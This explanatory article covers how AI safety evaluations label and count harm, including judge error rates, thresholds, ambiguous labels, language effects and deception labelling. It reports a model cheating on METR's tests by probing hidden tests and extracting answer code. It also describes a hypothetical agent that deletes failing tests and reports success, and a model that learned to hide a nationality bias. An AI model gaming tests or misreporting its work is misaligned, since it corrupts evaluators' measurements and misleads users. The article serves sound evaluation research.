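Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 responses are harmful. A model judge catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 90 + 495 = 585 responses. The reported harm rate is 5.85% when the true rate is 1%, and only 15% of the flags are right. A second chatbot with a true rate of 2%, twice that of the first, would have a reported rate of 6.7%, which is only about 15% higher.

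Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For the first chatbot, this gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1%. But when harm is rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If that rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply a true rate of 2.2%. Evaluators therefore need people to check many harmless responses, including ones that were not flagged, to estimate the false alarm rate accurately.

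Researchers often summarise a judge by its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless items, which here is 92.5%. Because this figure doesn't depend on how common harm is, it is useful for comparing judges across test sets, but it doesn't show that 85% of the flags are wrong.

A test that finds no harmful responses leaves some doubt about the true rate of harmful responses. If raters correctly label 1,000 responses and find none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

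### Where to put the threshold

When evaluators have to act on each response, the costs of the two errors determine how sure they should be. Blocking a response makes sense if the probability that it is harmful is greater than

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed harm)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is nine times as costly, it is 10%.

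That threshold is wrong for estimating a harm rate. Suppose each of 20 responses has a 15% chance of being harmful. A developer who fears missed harms should block all 20, but only about three are likely to be harmful. To estimate the rate, she should add up the probabilities instead of counting the blocked responses.

A mistake in setting the threshold can change a result even if the judge stays the same. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute re-examined a published detector of deceptive answers. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of these answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. With the threshold corrected, the detector caught 73.2%.

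### Refusing and answering harmlessly

Harm labels can be binary, three-way or graded. One common 5-point scale measures how far a response complies with a harmful request, from 1 for declining to 5 for doing everything the user asked. Another scale measures how much damage the response could do. A mildly insulting poem written on request might get a 5 for compliance and a 2 for damage.

The table applies three kinds of label to four invented responses to the user who wants to poison a neighbour's dog.

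| Response | Harmful? | Three-way label | Compliance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and suggests talking to the neighbour | No | Safe | 1 |
| Talks about dog breeds | No | Ambiguous | Unclear |
| Names a poison but gives no dose | Depends on the threshold | Ambiguous or harmful | 3 or 4 |
| Gives workable instructions | Yes | Harmful | 5 |

The binary label groups the refusal with the remarks about breeds, although only the refusal suggests that the chatbot recognised the danger. The three-way label separates them but may group the remarks about breeds with a partial answer. The compliance scale has no obvious place for a response that misses the point.

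Refusing is also different from being harmless. A chatbot can answer a risky question harmlessly, as response A did in the wine example, and a refusal can do harm if it withholds an urgent warning. It is safer to record separately whether the chatbot refused and whether the response was harmful.

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Van Doren and Ford (2025) had raters score the possible damage from 2,904 responses on a scale of 1 to 5. The responses came from four models given prompts written to provoke harm. When raters gave a 1, they also marked whether the model had refused outright. About 62% of responses from Mistral's Pixtral 12B counted as harmful, compared with about 11% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Van Doren and Ford don't say which scores count as harmful, so readers can't tell whether the 62% includes responses that raters found only mildly harmful.

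Van Doren and Ford, who work at the data-labelling company Appen, recommend reporting both how often a model refuses and how harmful its other responses are. Suppose one chatbot refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 20. Another refuses 20 and gives harmful answers to 16 of the other 80. The first has the lower overall harm rate, 10% against 16%, but half of the answers it gives are harmful, compared with a fifth of the second chatbot's. If the requests are realistic, the overall rate is what matters to the public. The rate among answers shows how much a developer relies on refusals, which users may find ways around.

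The raters' agreement was high overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, but notably lower for Claude's responses. Van Doren and Ford attribute this to Claude's many refusals rather than to real disagreement about harm. That is plausible, because alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly every response gets the same score.

### How ambiguous labels change a ranking

Suppose evaluators test models X and Y on 100 prompts each. X gives 10 harmful responses, 20 ambiguous ones and 70 safe ones. Y gives 15 harmful, 5 ambiguous and 80 safe.

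| Treatment of ambiguous responses | Harm rate of X | Harm rate of Y | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 10% | 15% | X |
| Leave out | 12.5% | 15.8% | X |
| Count as half harmful | 20% | 17.5% | Y |
| Count as harmful | 30% | 20% | Y |

Y looks safer whenever an ambiguous response counts for more than a third of a harmful one. The best way to count the 25 ambiguous responses depends on what they contain. Counting them as safe is reasonable if they are remarks about dog breeds, but not if they are incomplete recipes.

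In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Shaik, Li and Luo found that this choice changes the order of models in real rankings. They ran 26 small open models (124 million to 4 billion parameters) through five public benchmarks. In four of these, each response scored 0 if harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous or 1 if safe, and a model's safety score was the average across its responses.

A score of 0.5 means different things in different benchmarks. In HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, it means the model neither complied nor explicitly refused. In AirBench, which draws its prompts from regulations and company policies, it covers ambiguous or partial responses. In Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 short and plainly unsafe prompts, it means a response may be unsafe but isn't clearly so. For SALAD-Bench, the researchers had to create the middle category from a judge's estimated probability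 of harm. They set the cutoffs separately for each model, so the same probability could count as safe for one model and ambiguous for another.

Shaik and colleagues then recalculated the rankings after counting ambiguous responses as harmful, counting them as safe, counting them as something in between, or leaving them out. For 16 of the models, they did this with labels from two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. On HarmBench, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.44 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.50 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, where few labels were ambiguous, the gap was about one place.

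The two judges labelled the same 6,400 HarmBench responses as follows.

| | Llama: harmful | Llama: ambiguous | Llama: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: harmful | 234 | 196 | 2 |
| GPT-4o: ambiguous | 502 | 2,594 | 437 |
| GPT-4o: safe | 261 | 233 | 1,941 |

One judge said "harmful" and the other "safe" on 4% of responses. On another 21%, only one judge said "ambiguous". Shaik and colleagues conclude that judges agree reliably on clear responses and that most disagreements involve borderline ones.

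GPT-4o labelled 6.8% of the responses harmful and Llama labelled 15.6% harmful, so switching the judge from GPT-4o to Llama would more than double a published harm rate. The 4% figure is low partly because so many responses were ambiguous. When both judges gave a firm label, they contradicted each other 11% of the time. On Simple Safety Tests, they did so 12% of the time, although the prompts were simpler and the rankings much steadier.

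The ambiguous labels were more common when a response was less fluent or had little to do with the prompt, so a safety score partly measures how well a model writes. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, gave harmful responses to only 1% of the HarmBench prompts, but 86% of its responses were ambiguous, and its average score was 0.56. Danube 3.1, a newer and much larger chat model from H2O, gave harmful responses to 47% of the prompts and scored 0.36. GPT-2's better score probably reflects its inability to follow instructions more than its caution.

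Shaik and colleagues also propose reporting an adjusted score, which multiplies the average by the share of responses that aren't ambiguous. This lowers GPT-2 to 0.08 and Danube to 0.23, so Danube, which was harmful 47% of the time, now ranks above GPT-2, which was harmful 1% of the time. A model with only ambiguous responses scores 0, the same as one with only harmful responses. The researchers describe the adjusted score as a diagnostic and not a calibrated measure of safety. Reporting the three shares separately, which they also recommend, is clearer than either score.

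These results apply mainly to small models, because larger ones received far fewer ambiguous labels on AirBench. No humans checked the labels, so the study shows that the rankings are unstable but not which ranking is right.

### How the judge and the language change a label

Models also get different harm labels depending on the language they answer in. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request came with a link to a web page that would help the user do harm. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then answer or refuse. When a model fetched the page, GPT-4o scored its response on the 5-point compliance scale, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful.

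To check GPT-4o as a judge, one native speaker each of English, Chinese and Hindi scored 400 responses. Their scores exactly matched GPT-4o's for 85%, 81% and 78% of responses respectively. Because there was only one person per language, the researchers couldn't tell how often native speakers would disagree with each other.

The researchers had no native speakers to check the harm labels in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, so they machine-translated samples of the responses into English and had GPT-4o score them again. In one sample of 163 Igbo responses, the share labelled harmful rose from 46.6% to 57.1%, with 31 responses changing from harmless to harmful and 14 from harmful to harmless. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the Igbo text, or the translation may have made vague passages sound more definite, and only someone who reads Igbo could tell which.

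Many of these changes happened close to the threshold. Across four samples of Igbo and Swahili responses, the labels before and after translation matched 72% to 90% of the time when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful, and 90% to 95% of the time when the threshold was 4. The higher threshold gives more consistent labels, but responses that engage with a harmful request without giving prohibited details no longer count as harmful.

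Other judges also produced different rates of harmful responses. Labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched GPT-4o's on 73% to 86% of responses in the four languages for which the study had no native speakers. Gemini labelled fewer responses harmful than GPT-4o did in all four.

As in *BMMS*, judges could agree on a comparison while giving different rates. In one experiment, the researchers translated the web page and told four commercial models to answer either in English or in the page's language. Using the page's language raised the harm rate from 50.3% to 57.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 48.7% to 54.1% with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. The second increase is about a quarter smaller. Both judges come from the same company and used the same rubric, so they may share some errors.

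A low harm rate in another language may only mean that a model writes that language badly. Nawal and colleagues had another model sort the responses labelled harmless by the reason they were harmless. When the four smallest models answered in Chinese or Hindi, 40.0% of these responses were real refusals, and in 51.5% the model either blamed the language or failed to produce a usable answer. In Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were refusals. No people checked this sorting, and some of the vague answers may have been deliberate attempts to avoid helping. If those don't count as failures, the 51.5% falls to 34.5%.

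The study also shows why a harm rate needs a clear denominator. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3% of the English requests, and 44.4% of its answers after fetching were harmful. For Haitian Creole requests, the figures were 73.6% and 36.9%. The model therefore looks safer in Haitian Creole when harm is measured per answer after fetching, even though the share of all requests that led to such a harmful answer rises from about 9% in English to 27% in Haitian Creole.

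The software records every use of a tool, so nobody had to judge whether a model fetched the page. On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. This result depends on how well the researchers translated the requests, but not on GPT-4o's judgment of harm.

### When an agent cheats on a test

Even with a record of an agent's actions, evaluators must decide how to classify them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

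METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup.

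| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The technology news site The Decoder points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so the treatment also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks somewhat behind it or far ahead.

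Cheating can have such a large effect because the success rate depends on how evaluators count it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if evaluators discard those runs (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it would be shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure and longer if it counts as success. The estimate is especially uncertain for long tasks, because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

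Each treatment also has its own bias. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success mixes skill at the task with skill at beating the test. Discarding the runs would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but here discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

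All three treatments also depend on detecting the cheating. Even under METR's usual rule, a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. METR adds that a task's wording and the prompts around it can affect how often a model cheats.

METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In a safety evaluation, cheating is itself a finding. Evaluators who record only "failed" can't later tell whether a model was unable to do a task or broke the rules, so they should label success and rule-breaking separately.

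### Why intent is harder to label than acts

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent deletes the failing tests and reports that all tests pass. Evaluators could ask several questions about this, and the later ones need more evidence.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the tests? | The log of its actions |
| Did the task forbid this? | The user's instructions |
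| Was the report misleading? | The report and the state of the program |
| Did the agent know that it was misleading? | Its written reasoning, or its behaviour in related situations |
| Did it intend to mislead the user? | Whether it would have reported differently to a user who could easily check |

Two raters with the log can settle the first question in seconds, but to answer the last two they have to attribute beliefs and aims to a language model.

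Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare it with simpler behaviour in animals. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think.

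Labellers may be unable to tell from a transcript whether a model planned its behaviour. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may have picked up the wording as a habit. Researchers can test this by changing what the model believes about its audience and seeing whether its behaviour changes, but this takes far more work than reading one transcript.

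Role play causes another problem. In one scenario from a test called MASK, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own posture and steady voice. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but the model seems to have been writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted that doubt.

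Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it kept saying so even when questioned. This claim was false but may not have been a lie. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always identified itself as Gemini once it was told to stop role-playing.

Labels for lying don't depend on the model's intent, but they still depend on its beliefs. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. Researchers often test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie, and label the trained falsehoods as lies. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model, trained to believe secretly that its user was a woman, assumed in 23% of new situations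 that the user was a man. If a detector classifies this model as honest when it denies knowing the user's gender, the detector may be right, even though the denial is labelled a lie.

For a better test, they trained 13 models and looked for the hidden belief in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. They also checked some of the beliefs in new tasks. For example, a model with the hidden belief that its user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's diary into French.

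Three detectors that don't read the chain of thought had achieved a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models researchers had merely instructed to lie. On the newly trained models, they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. A model judge that reads the chain of thought scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their method favoured this judge because they kept only lies visible in the chain of thought.

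Part of the drop may come from badly placed thresholds. One detector still scored lies higher than honest answers in about 75% of random pairs, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold suited these models poorly.

When a model states a plan to deceive in its chain of thought, that is good evidence of deception. But if evaluators label a model honest whenever it states no such plan, they will mislabel all unstated deception. Smith and colleagues expect this to matter more as models become able to plan without writing their reasoning down. They think agents may provide better evidence than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says, although a contradiction may have an innocent explanation.

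Language models used as judges add their own labelling errors. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) tested language models on deceptive and truthful texts. The models tended to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty and accepted many deceptive stories because the tone seemed sincere. A judge like this could label an honest mistake as a lie and miss a convincing lie.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a rubric that guards against some of these errors. The judge must not infer deception from a wrong answer alone, or from reasoning in which the model considers deceiving and then decides against it. If the evidence also fits an innocent explanation, the judge must answer "none". This label means there is too little evidence of deception, not that the response is honest. However, the study's statistics count every "none" as no deception, so the resulting rate is the share of responses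 with clear signs of deception, which may be lower than the share that are deceptive.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can interpret a harm rate only if the report explains how the evaluators produced it. At a minimum, they need:

- the definition of harm and the exact question, including whether a refusal can count as harmful
- the threshold, and how the evaluators chose it
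- the number of responses with each label, including ambiguous and unusable ones
- the denominator, such as all requests or only those the model answered
- the judge's exact version and prompt, and the languages in the test
- how many labels people checked, how the evaluators chose them, and how often people disagreed with the judge

Suppose a judge labels 2,000 responses and calls 60 harmful, 140 ambiguous and 1,800 harmless. The reported harm rate could be from 3% to 10%, depending on how many of the ambiguous responses are counted as harmful. People then check a sample from each group.

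| Judge's label | Responses | Checked by people | Found harmful | Estimated harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Ambiguous | 140 | 140 | 35 | 35 |
| Harmless | 1,800 | 300 | 3 | 18 |

The estimated harm rate is 101 out of 2,000, or about 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless group, where finding three harmful responses in a sample of 300 is consistent with about 4 to 52 among all 1,800. The overall rate could therefore be between about 4% and 7%. If people had checked only the flagged and ambiguous responses, the evaluators would have reported 4.2% without knowing how many harmful responses the judge had missed.

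Evaluators should also disclose who could change or block their reports. METR published all three treatments of cheating and noted that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it understood this review as a check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
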